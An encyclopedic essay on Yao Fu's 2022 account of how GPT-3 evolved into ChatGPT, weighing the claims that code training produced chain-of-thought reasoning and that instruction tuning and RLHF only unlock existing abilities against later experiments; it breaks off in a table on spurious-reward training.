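# Yao Fu's essays tracing where large language model abilities come from

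## The 2022 essay and its account of how GPT-3 became ChatGPT

*How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* is an online essay about where the abilities of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, came from. Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot (2022) started writing it on 8 December and published it on Fu's Notion site three days later. They lined up the language models that OpenAI had released since 2020, noted what each could do that earlier ones could not, and credited each new ability to whatever OpenAI had changed in training. They offered this as a roadmap for anyone trying to reproduce GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT. Most of the debate since then has been about the essay's claims that training on computer code produced step-by-step reasoning and that later tuning only brings out abilities a model already has, with some drawbacks.

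Fu was a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh at the time, and the essay came out of work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Fu's own biography lists a bachelor's degree at Peking University (2013–2018), a master's at Columbia (2018–2020) and the Edinburgh doctorate (2020–2024) under Mirella Lapata. It does not include Fu's later move to Google DeepMind. A different Yao Fu, whose name has the same Chinese characters, was also a doctoral student at Edinburgh in some of those years. That Fu came from Sun Yat-sen University, worked under Luo Mai on running language models efficiently across computing clusters, and is an author of the ServerlessLLM system, but did not write the ChatGPT essay.

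### The stages of training

A language model of this kind starts with pretraining, the largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with a related but useless sentence.

Users can still get the model to perform a task through in-context learning. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains an instruction but no examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This helps most on multi-step problems, such as the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. That benchmark was standard in 2022 and 2023, but models now score near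 the maximum on it.

After pretraining, developers tune the base model. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. OpenAI (2022) described this process for ChatGPT. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with data from InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following model, recast as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train the chatbot to score highly. Tuning a model to behave as people want can reduce its performance on other tasks, a loss OpenAI calls the alignment tax.

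### The family tree

Fu and colleagues traced ChatGPT back to the original GPT-3, which was called davinci in OpenAI's API, the company's paid interface for outside users. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They attributed its fluent text to the next-token objective, its knowledge of the world to the training corpus, and its capacity to store that knowledge to the number of parameters. They called the source of in-context learning "still elusive" but guessed that it might come from examples of the same task appearing next to one another in the training batches.

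OpenAI developed GPT-3 along two branches. On the code branch, it fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 variant on source code to make Codex, which became code-cushman-001 in the API. On the instruction branch, it produced davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-001. Fu and colleagues traced the later models to code-davinci-002, a 2022 model trained on text and code. Despite its name, they judged it probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for ordinary language too. Supervised instruction tuning turned it into text-davinci-002, and RLHF produced text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

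| Model | Training step | Ability credited to the step | Ability weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining | Text generation, world knowledge, in-context learning | |
| davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 | Instruction tuning | Following instructions, generalising to unseen tasks | |
| code-cushman-001 | Training on code | Writing and understanding code | |
| code-davinci-002 | Training on text and code | Chain-of-thought reasoning, better coding, probably links across long distances in a text | |
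| text-davinci-002 | Supervised instruction tuning | Better zero-shot answers | In-context learning, reasoning |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | Fuller answers closer to human values, some in-context learning regained | |
| ChatGPT | RLHF on dialogue | Keeping track of a conversation, refusing questions beyond its knowledge | Nearly all in-context learning |

In their version of the table, Fu and colleagues wrote "why?" beside the entries for chain-of-thought reasoning and the refusal to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They were also unsure whether RLHF had restored text-davinci-003's in-context learning, because OpenAI had mixed ordinary language modelling into the RLHF stage, and that may have restored it instead.

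Throughout the table, Fu distinguishes between unlocking an ability the base model already has and injecting a new one. Fu and colleagues thought that pretraining on code may have injected reasoning ability. They thought instruction tuning and RLHF only unlocked existing abilities, mainly because the tuning data is tiny compared with the pretraining data.

### The tree against OpenAI's documents

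The tree was partly documented and partly guesswork. Fu and colleagues referred readers to OpenAI's model index for researchers, a page since taken down that listed the company's API models and how it had trained them. The index supports the main line of the tree, in which text-davinci-003 builds on text-davinci-002, which builds on code-davinci-002. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) reported the same lineage from the index as it stood on 15 January 2023.

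Fu and colleagues contradicted themselves about code-davinci-002. In one passage they called it the base model. Elsewhere, and in their table, they said OpenAI trained it on text and code and then tuned it on instructions, joining the two earlier branches. The index lists it as a base model suited to pure code completion, so they were probably wrong that it joined the branches, at least as far as instruction tuning goes. If so, the correction helps their unlocking claim, which needs evidence of what a base model can do before anyone tunes it. The strength of code-davinci-002 would be poor evidence of that if the model had already been tuned on instructions.

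The least certain step in the lineage is the one from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) drew the lineage from OpenAI's documentation in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, and they used a dashed arrow for this step because OpenAI had not explained how the training of the two series differed. Fu and colleagues suspected that code-davinci-002 did not descend from davinci. Its training data ran to 2021, while davinci's stopped in 2019. Its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was 8,192 tokens, compared with davinci's 2,048, and the way GPT models mark word order is hard to extend beyond the length they were trained on. They also speculated that OpenAI had moved to a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network on each token and so allows a much larger network. Microsoft's *Codex models and Azure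 OpenAI Service* describes the Codex series as a descendant of GPT-3, which leaves open whether code-davinci-002 was built from davinci.

AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. In that description, OpenAI did not specify how much of the blend was code, or whether code was included from the start or added later.

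The essay and OpenAI's documentation also differ on a few smaller points. Fu and colleagues matched text-davinci-001 to the supervised model in the InstructGPT paper, but the index matches that model to davinci-instruct-beta alone. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which uses human-written demonstrations and model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. So text-davinci-002 did not learn from human examples alone, and its training already included some selection by human preference before RLHF. ChatGPT's lineage is even less clear. In its launch post, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. The index later listed gpt-3.5-turbo, the version for developers, as an improvement on text-davinci-003, whereas Fu and colleagues had drawn ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 as siblings.

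They also dated the first tests of code-davinci-002 to between April and July 2022, but *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) dates the model's API release to 15 March. OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a later replacement for the original davinci and is unrelated to the two "-002" models in the tree.

### Working from outside

Fu and colleagues based the essay on OpenAI's papers and model index, published benchmark results such as Stanford's HELM evaluation, and what people had noticed while using the models. They ran no training experiments for it. When a later model had an ability that an earlier one lacked, they asked what OpenAI had changed in between.

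Comparing successive models to find the source of an ability works well if only one thing changed between them. Between davinci and code-davinci-002, OpenAI added code, about two years of newer text and a longer context window, and quite possibly started from a different and larger network. Any of these could have improved reasoning. A controlled test would train two models that differ in a single ingredient, but hardly anyone could afford that at this scale in 2022. Fu and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute, which was to compare code-cushman-001 with Google's T5 and its instruction-tuned version Flan-T5, all of which have 11 or 12 billion parameters. Nobody had made this comparison, and it would have been a rough test because T5 has a different architecture (a separate encoder reads the input) and code-cushman-001 had its own pretraining.

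The essay has less evidence for the latest models. ChatGPT had been public for under two weeks and had no API, so it was hard to test on standard benchmarks. For the RLHF models, Fu and his co-authors relied on the community's impressions, which they admitted were "not very statistically strict".

Ye and colleagues later ran some of the missing comparisons, testing six of the models on nine language-understanding tasks with 21 datasets. Their results for davinci fit the first two rows of the table. With no examples in the prompt, davinci often failed to give a usable answer once the researchers removed the word "Answer" from the end. With three examples, it did far better at tasks such as labelling parts of speech. So after pretraining, davinci could learn in context but could not reliably follow instructions. The researchers tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset,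 but used the full datasets for the two newest models. Because the tests compared finished models, they could rank them but not isolate what made them differ.

### What the authors were sure of, and what they took back

In an FAQ at the end, Fu and colleagues graded their main claims by the strength of the evidence. Conclusions had many pieces of evidence behind them, hypotheses had some positive evidence but not enough, and educated guesses had only circumstantial evidence.

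Fu and his co-authors gave their top grade to one claim, that models generalise to unseen tasks because developers scaled up instruction tuning, and counted at least four papers in support. They offered as a hypothesis, one they "tend to believe", that reasoning comes from training on code. They made an educated guess that GPT-3.5 grew from a larger base model than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They called the claim that instruction tuning unlocks abilities the model already has a "strong hypothesis", a grade that isn't on their scale, and added that it was "hard not to believe". Their main support for it was the difference in size between the pretraining and instruction-tuning datasets, which is thin evidence for that much confidence.

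The grades don't always match the text above them. In the section on RLHF, the authors stated flatly that all the abilities were already in the model. In the body text on code, they described their observations as correlations and called the source of chain-of-thought an open research problem, which was more careful than their readers tended to be.

Fu kept editing the page until 16 May 2023, and surviving copies often have the old wording beside the new. The most important correction came from Denny Zhou of Google Brain, a co-author of the original chain-of-thought paper. Fu and colleagues had written that text-davinci-001 could not do chain-of-thought. Because that model had been instruction-tuned but, they presumed, trained on little or no code, they considered code the "number one suspect" for the source of the ability. Zhou pointed out that text-davinci-001 could do chain-of-thought,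 only much worse. This weakened the case for code, since nearly anything that improves a model can produce a difference of degree. Fu corrected the sentence in the argument but left "cannot do chain-of-thought reasoning" at the top of the same section.

Other edits also made the essay more cautious. It first described the early models as "only" code or text models, and later as "mainly" one or the other. The claim that OPT, Meta's open imitation of GPT-3, "should" have the same latent abilities as GPT-3 became a claim that it "might" have them "partially". The edits left one inconsistency: the share of code in the training data of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, is given as 5% in one passage and 8% in another.

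The FAQ also discussed why the open models were so weak. The authors guessed that OPT's weakness came from unstable training. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model of similar size, they wrote that they did not know, and later added a guess that it had trained for too few steps. Jingfeng Yang's *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) gives a fuller explanation. Yang blamed pretraining data poorly filtered for quality, with too many duplicates in OPT's and too little variety in BLOOM's. Yang also blamed corpora smaller than those behind GPT-3 and PaLM, and problems in the training runs, in particular number formats and mid-run adjustments that hurt stability or performance.

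### Emergence

The question of why some very large models disappoint had come up before ChatGPT existed. On 20 November 2022, Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) published a post on emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and appear in larger ones. They took up the idea that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had set out that June, and concentrated on complex reasoning, reasoning with knowledge, and robustness to inputs unlike the training data. They thought these abilities might justify moving from fine-tuning small models to prompting large ones, even though large models were "expensive, hard to access, and potentially not as good". In a note to the Chinese version, Fu recalled finishing the post a month before ChatGPT came out, though the dates put the gap at ten days.

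A summary signed only "Architect", which appears to follow the post, gives rough thresholds. Chain-of-thought starts to beat ordinary prompting at about 62 billion parameters and beats fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter models at about 175 billion. OPT and BLOOM were big enough but still fell short. If size wasn't sufficient, something in the training had to account for the rest, and the December essay tried to identify it.

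Researchers also disputed whether emergence is real. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a benchmark gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time scores about 11%, and one at 95% scores about 60%, so a smooth improvement in the underlying skill produces a jump in the score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, defended a version of emergence based on pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of model size. In their experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until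 the loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with smooth metrics.

This matters less for the essay than the word "emergent" in its subtitle suggests, because most steps in the tree compare kinds of training rather than model sizes. But it does bear on Zhou's correction, since a strict all-or-nothing score can make a weak ability look like a missing one. The claim that "text-davinci-001 cannot do chain-of-thought" may have been that kind of mistake.

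### Reception

Fu and colleagues finished a Chinese version of the essay on 18 December 2022, a week after the original, with Zhijiang Guo of the University of Cambridge as co-translator. Readers reposted it on sites such as Cnblogs. The Chinese version differs slightly from the English. In a bilingual copy, the Chinese describes text-davinci-001's chain-of-thought ability as not strong, where the English beside it still has "cannot". The Chinese also omits the speculation about a mixture of experts and adds a glossary for newcomers.

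Fu's essay, written from outside OpenAI, had become the standard account, and teachers and explainers used it too. Chenghao Yang of the University of Chicago made a 16-slide lecture, *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models*, which Yang described as "mostly based on Yao Fu's blog". A short English primer, *GPT Lineage*, retells the family tree and credits Fu. Both repeat the mistake about code-davinci-002, although an OpenAI page listed it as a base model. The slides label it as language modelling and code training followed by instruction tuning, and the primer describes it as a combination of InstructGPT's tuning and Codex.

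The record of Fu's doctoral thesis, *Improving complex reasoning in large language models* (2025), lists the essay among the related works alongside the conference papers. Fu's biography mentions the blog specifically for proposing the connection between code and reasoning in the "early days".

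## Whether training on code produced step-by-step reasoning

The hypothesis is that language models learn to reason in steps partly by reading programs. A program splits a task into small operations, orders them and stores each result for later use. A model learning to predict the next line of code gets a lot of practice with this pattern, and might then follow it in English when a prompt asks for a chain-of-thought. Code can also be a sizeable part of the pretraining data, which is why Fu, Peng and Khot thought it might inject the ability rather than unlock one the model already had.

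### The evidence in the essay

Much of their evidence came from comparing models trained with and without code. By their account, the original GPT-3 had no code training and could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. Instruction tuning alone wasn't enough, since text-davinci-001 still did it badly. PaLM, whose training data was 5% or 8% code depending on the passage, could do it, as could code-davinci-002 and the models built on it. They also noted that OpenAI had collected 159 GB of code for Codex, about 28% as much as GPT-3's 570 GB of training data. That percentage compares two datasets, though, and isn't the share of code in code-davinci-002's training data.

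Small models provide the best evidence that training on code produced step-by-step reasoning. In the HELM evaluation, models trained on code reasoned well in ordinary language, including code-cushman-001, which has only 12 billion parameters. The larger text-davinci-001 sometimes did worse than code-cushman-001 at chain-of-thought reasoning. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which Fu and his co-authors believed ran on a 12-billion-parameter model, could also do chain-of-thought reasoning. Bigger models usually reason better, so size can't explain why code-cushman-001 sometimes outperformed text-davinci-001. Instruction tuning might explain it, because the essay's table shows that it weakened the reasoning of text-davinci-002, and it could have done the same to text-davinci-001.

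Fu and colleagues also had the intuition that procedural programming resembles solving a task step by step, and object-oriented programming resembles breaking a complex task into simpler ones. They cited Peter Liu's suggestion that code teaches a model to connect distant parts of a text, because code has to close brackets and refer back to earlier definitions. These ideas make it plausible that training on code contributed to step-by-step reasoning, but recipes, proofs and textbook solutions also go step by step, and GPT-3's training data presumably included plenty of those.

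Fu, Peng and Khot described all of this as correlation and wrote that there was "no hard evidence showing training on code is absolutely the reason". The models also differed in size, data, date and tuning, so something else, such as better math text, could have produced the same pattern.

Fu and his co-authors proposed comparing code-cushman-001, T5 and Flan-T5, which would have isolated the effect of instruction tuning but not of code. The essay describes the three models' training data as similar because all of them drew on C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web, but by its own figures C4 supplied only about 60% of GPT-3's data. To isolate the effect of code, the right comparison for code-cushman-001 was the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 variant that OpenAI had turned into Codex, but they presumed that variant was internal to OpenAI.

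Researchers still attribute gains in reasoning to code without controlling for other differences between models. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) credits code in the pretraining data for Llama 3's lead on GSM8K over Llama 2, an earlier Meta model of similar size. But Meta also trained Llama 3 on far more data of every kind.

### Complexity-based prompting

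Another item on the essay's list came from Fu's own research at the Allen Institute. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (presented at ICLR in 2023), Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) concluded that the best chain-of-thought prompts use the worked examples with the most reasoning steps, counting each line of a solution as a step. Their eight examples for GSM8K averaged nine steps, compared with 3.4 in the handwritten prompt that most researchers were using.

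Fu and colleagues also favored reasoning chains with more steps when choosing the model's final answer. An existing method called self-consistency samples many chains for one question and takes the most common answer. They sampled 50 chains but counted only the answers from those with the most steps, and counting 30 to 40 chains typically worked best.

Suppose a bakery makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 45 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. The right answer is 9 bags. A model writes five chains of reasoning. Two of them, with six and five steps, subtract the 45 rolls and reach 9. The other three, with four, two and two steps, leave out the sale and reach 24. A vote among all five gives 24, by three to two. A vote among the three chains with the most steps gives 9, by two to one. Favoring long chains hurts accuracy if the model makes its mistakes in them, but on the datasets Fu and his coauthors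 tested, voting among the simplest chains always did worse than voting among all of them.

| Method | text-davinci-002, GSM8K score (%) | code-davinci-002, GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten examples, one chain | 48.1 | 61.0 |
| Complex examples, one chain | 55.4 | 66.6 |
| Complex examples, vote among all 50 chains | 71.5 | 82.6 |
| Complex examples, vote among the most complex chains | 72.6 | 82.9 |

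The 82.9% score was a record in 2022 but has since been surpassed. Most of the improvement came from the choice of examples and from voting itself. Counting only the complex chains in the vote added 1.1 points for one model and 0.3 for the other, and 0.3 points is about four questions on this test.

Prompts with more steps are also longer, so Fu and colleagues checked whether length explained the gain. Eight examples of nine steps each scored 58.5% on a validation set of 200 GSM8K questions, while 24 examples of three steps each, with the same total number of steps, scored 51%. Choosing the examples with the most characters instead of the most steps scored 57%, only three fewer correct answers. The gap was much wider on MathQA, a noisier set of math problems, where choosing by steps scored 42.5% and choosing by characters scored 31%. Complex examples did not help small models.

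The essay cites this work because code-davinci-002 scored highest. But text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002 after instruction tuning, so both models had the same training on code, and that training can't explain the gap of ten points or more between them. Instruction tuning may have lowered text-davinci-002's score.

### Experiments that vary the code

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, made an early attempt at a controlled test. They took PanGu, a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters and no code in its training, and trained a counterpart of the same size on similar text plus 50 GB of Python. The counterpart did better on all six main tasks. For example, it scored 28.7% against PanGu's 27.0% on questions from China's bar exam, and 36.1% against 32.2% on analogies. On a logic test it scored 40.9% against 36.4%, but every score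 they report for that test is a multiple of 1/22, so the difference is probably a single question. Adding code during instruction tuning rather than pretraining helped with programming and had mixed effects on everything else.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, pointed out that this comparison didn't isolate the effect of code either. The model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion, and their architectures and optimizer settings differed slightly. Some of the gain may come from the additional training.

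Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought, and the result does not fit the hypothesis well. Given a chain of reasoning, the text-only model rose from 32.2% to 69.6% on analogies, a slightly larger gain than that of the model trained with code, which rose from 36.1% to 72.8%. However, the researchers had put the reasoning into the prompt, so the models only had to read it and answer, whereas the essay was about models that write their own reasoning.

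Later teams properly controlled for the amount of data. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share of code from none to all. Scores on language reasoning peaked at 25% code, a relative gain of 3.4% over the text-only model (from 50 to 51.7, for example). Scores on world knowledge fell as code replaced text, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

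The order of training mattered more than the share of code. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text beat the text-only baseline on language reasoning by 8.8%. One that started on an even mix of code and text before moving to text gained 8.2%, and its world knowledge also improved by about 4%, so losing knowledge isn't inevitable. But these results measure reasoning through tasks such as question answering, sentence completion and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Aryabumi and colleagues didn't test the models on multi-step problems, which models this small would mostly have failed.

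A code share of about a quarter has held up fairly well for language tasks. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and put the best range at 15–25%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models of 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters could be trained on up to 50% Python with no loss on language tasks. They also became much better at bAbI, a set of simple puzzles about keeping track of a changing situation. This is probably the result closest to the essay's intuition, because following variables through a program requires the same kind of tracking. The gain was clear when Python replaced text from C4, whose makers had filtered code out, but less clear with OSCAR, a web corpus that already contained some code.

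Petty and colleagues tested whether training on code made models worse at some tasks as well as better at others. They trained models of 374 million parameters, five for each mixture, either replacing text with code in a fixed budget of 132 billion tokens or keeping all the text and adding code. Code improved performance on multi-digit arithmetic, most of all with longer numbers, and on turning sentences into logical formulas. In the fixed-budget runs, arithmetic performance peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to decline. Code made models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding what a group of words had in common, working out what a speaker was implying and recalling general knowledge, even when it was added without removing any text.

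Training on code made results vary more across BIG-bench tasks and improved results on the tasks that benefited most. Petty and colleagues concluded that code helps on balance, but the change in the average was not statistically significant in the results they describe in detail, which cover multiple-choice tasks under the fixed budget.

### Harder math and larger corpora

We can learn little about difficult math from models this small. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked at a more realistic scale, using a corpus of 10 trillion tokens sorted into seven domains. They separated "pure" code, meaning standalone programs stripped of comments and explanations, from documents that mix code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Then they replaced the pure code with more of everything else and compared models trained on the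 two versions of the corpus.

The model with pure code was much better at programming, as expected, and scored 14% lower on average across the math benchmarks. GSM8K barely moved. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the drop was 23%. These are relative changes, which look large when scores are low. The appendix gives absolute scores for four further pairs of models:

| Model | GSM8K, with / without pure code | MATH500, with / without | OlympiadBench, with / without |
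|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| Mixture of 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

In all four pairs, the model with pure code did worse on MATH500, a 500-problem version of MATH. It did better on olympiad problems, although Zhao and colleagues report a 47% drop there for their main model. Their appendix also lists identical averages for two different models in several categories, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. It is safe to say that pure code gives no general boost to math, but the evidence that it damages hard math is weaker.

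This doesn't flatly contradict Aryabumi and colleagues, who tested easier, mostly verbal tasks and used a broader definition of code. Some of their models trained on markup such as HTML and Markdown, which contains a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues think such mixed material produced many of the gains earlier researchers credited to code.

The experiment also measures a trade-off, since each token of code replaces a token of other data, which here included math. When Zhao and colleagues removed the math documents instead, the 32-expert model's GSM8K score fell from 54.6% to 25.3%. Code would have to improve reasoning a lot to make up for the math it displaces.

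### Structure without programs

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested which features of code might improve a model's reasoning. They damaged code in various ways and fine-tuned models on the damaged code, running 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some edits disrupted the layout, for instance by deleting all the spaces. Others kept the layout but obscured the meaning by renaming variables, replacing keywords with nonsense or swapping comments between programs.

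Changes to structure hurt performance more than changes to meaning, especially in math and programming. Code with absurd or misleading comments worked nearly as well as the original. Pseudocode and flowcharts often matched real code outside programming tasks, even though the team classed them as structural damage, so the exact syntax can't be what matters.

They also rewrote the programs as numbered steps in plain English, and these versions generally did worst. This fits poorly with the essay's analogy, because the English versions kept the procedure and its order, which were supposed to carry over to chain-of-thought.

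Fine-tuning can show only so much here, because modern base models have usually been trained on a great deal of code already, and a little more or less at the end may only adjust how they use it. The overall benefit of code was also modest. Waheed and colleagues compared no fine-tuning with fine-tuning on text, on code, and on an even mix of the two. One of the two options with code came first on 64% of language tasks, where chance would give about half. On math and code-understanding tasks the figure was 86%, which is more convincing.

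Zhao and colleagues tested whether structure matters in pretraining. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to find the math documents that looked most like code. It picked out solutions with indented layouts, explicit subgoals and intermediate checks. They gave these documents a larger share of the math data without increasing the total. Average math performance rose by 18% in relative terms and MATH by 23%, while GSM8K fell by 6% and programming hardly changed. The selected documents were also about five times as long as those in the original math data, so length could account for some of the gain. Still, training on math laid out like a program seems to help with hard problems, which training on code did not.

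### Necessary or only helpful

None of these teams tested the hypothesis directly, which would require training a large model with no code at all and then having it write out its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues came closest, but they kept the documents that mix code and prose in every run. Their 5-billion-parameter model trained without standalone programs solved 63% of GSM8K, so a model can learn to solve multi-step word problems without them, though it may still need some code with explanations around it.

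In their prompting paper, Fu and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompts on the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which was pretrained on C4, a corpus with the code filtered out. The model solved about half of MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and a fifth of GSM8K. Its instruction tuning had included worked reasoning chains, so it may have learned to reason in steps there. Either way, it had learned to do so, if not very well, with little help from code. Together with Denny Zhou's point that text-davinci-001 could do chain-of-thought reasoning, though badly, this suggests that code was never strictly necessary for step-by-step reasoning.

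That leaves a weaker claim, that training on code made code-davinci-002 so much better at reasoning than the models before it. The later experiments make this less likely than it looked in 2022, at least for standalone programs, because the gains they find are mostly small or limited to particular tasks. They can't rule it out, because OpenAI's training data probably contained plenty of code with explanations around it, and the company has not published a comparison with a version trained without code.

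## Whether instruction tuning and RLHF add abilities, and what they cost

Fu, Peng and Khot thought instruction tuning and RLHF only bring out abilities a model already has, usually with some loss of performance. They allowed that training on code may have added reasoning ability during pretraining.

### The argument from data size

Their argument that tuning unlocks abilities the model already has is mostly about quantity. OpenAI reported using 77,000 instructions to tune GPT-3, which was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Google's instruction tuning of PaLM to produce Flan-PaLM took 0.4% of the compute used in PaLM's pretraining. The GPT-3 figures are in different units, but if each instruction and its response came to 500 tokens, the tuning data would be 38.5 million tokens, or about 0.013% of the pretraining data.

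OpenAI had made the same argument when it introduced InstructGPT. The tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so OpenAI wrote that one could think of it this way: it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Unlocking can still make a big difference. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

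A small dataset can still teach a model something new, and Fu's next paper contains a likely example. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's T5 on 130,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which raised the 3-billion-parameter version's GSM8K score from 0.73% to 20.6%. The starting score gives little sign that T5 already had the ability, though it may have. Code-davinci-002, a much stronger model, generated the solutions, and that probably mattered more than the number of examples.

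Games are another problem for the argument. Programs have discovered new strategies for Go through reinforcement learning, even though the reward was the result of each game, which provides very little information.

The premise about compute is also dated, because OpenAI's 2% figure described RLHF in 2022. Developers have since trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 using large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. The larger this stage's share of the training budget, the less we can infer from its size about whether it adds abilities.

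In the 2025 thesis, Fu still uses "unlock" for instruction tuning and explains in a footnote that "we tend to view" the abilities as already in the base model, which is milder than the essay's "hard not to believe". Fu also describes learning from feedback as improving or enhancing abilities, including reasoning, whereas in the essay Fu had insisted that RLHF only unlocked them. The change in wording may not mean much, but the newer version is easier to defend.

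### Giving the base model many attempts

One way to look for hidden abilities is to let the base model try each problem many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will usually fail a single try, but it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. If reinforcement learning only unlocks abilities the base model already has, the base model should catch up with the tuned model as k grows.

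*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, compared open base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on math. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although the researchers mostly started those experiments from instruction-tuned models.

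With enough attempts, a model can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions the models could solve. For 24 of the base model's 25 questions, at least one chain of reasoning was valid. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass every test.

Reinforcement learning seemed to narrow what a model could do. Over one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also concluded that all the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models, but the direct evidence is thin. They measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, using 16 solutions to each of only two problems.

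Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's outputs, gave the opposite result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Together with the T5 result, this suggests that the essay was wrong to treat all later tuning alike. Supervised training on a better model's reasoning can add abilities, even when the dataset is small.

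Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change their result, and whether it holds for models that already reason at length. Shan Yang took up the second question in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), comparing each of 20 released models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning model it started from. Yang sampled eight answers per problem and split each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times. After subtracting cases where the reverse happened, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and math problem sets.

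At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On one group of problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from shorter answers. Yang also resampled or read answers to 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of those successes held up. However, the starting models had already gone through distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

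### Random rewards

A more surprising argument for unlocking comes from rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on the MATH-500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
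| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random reward) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

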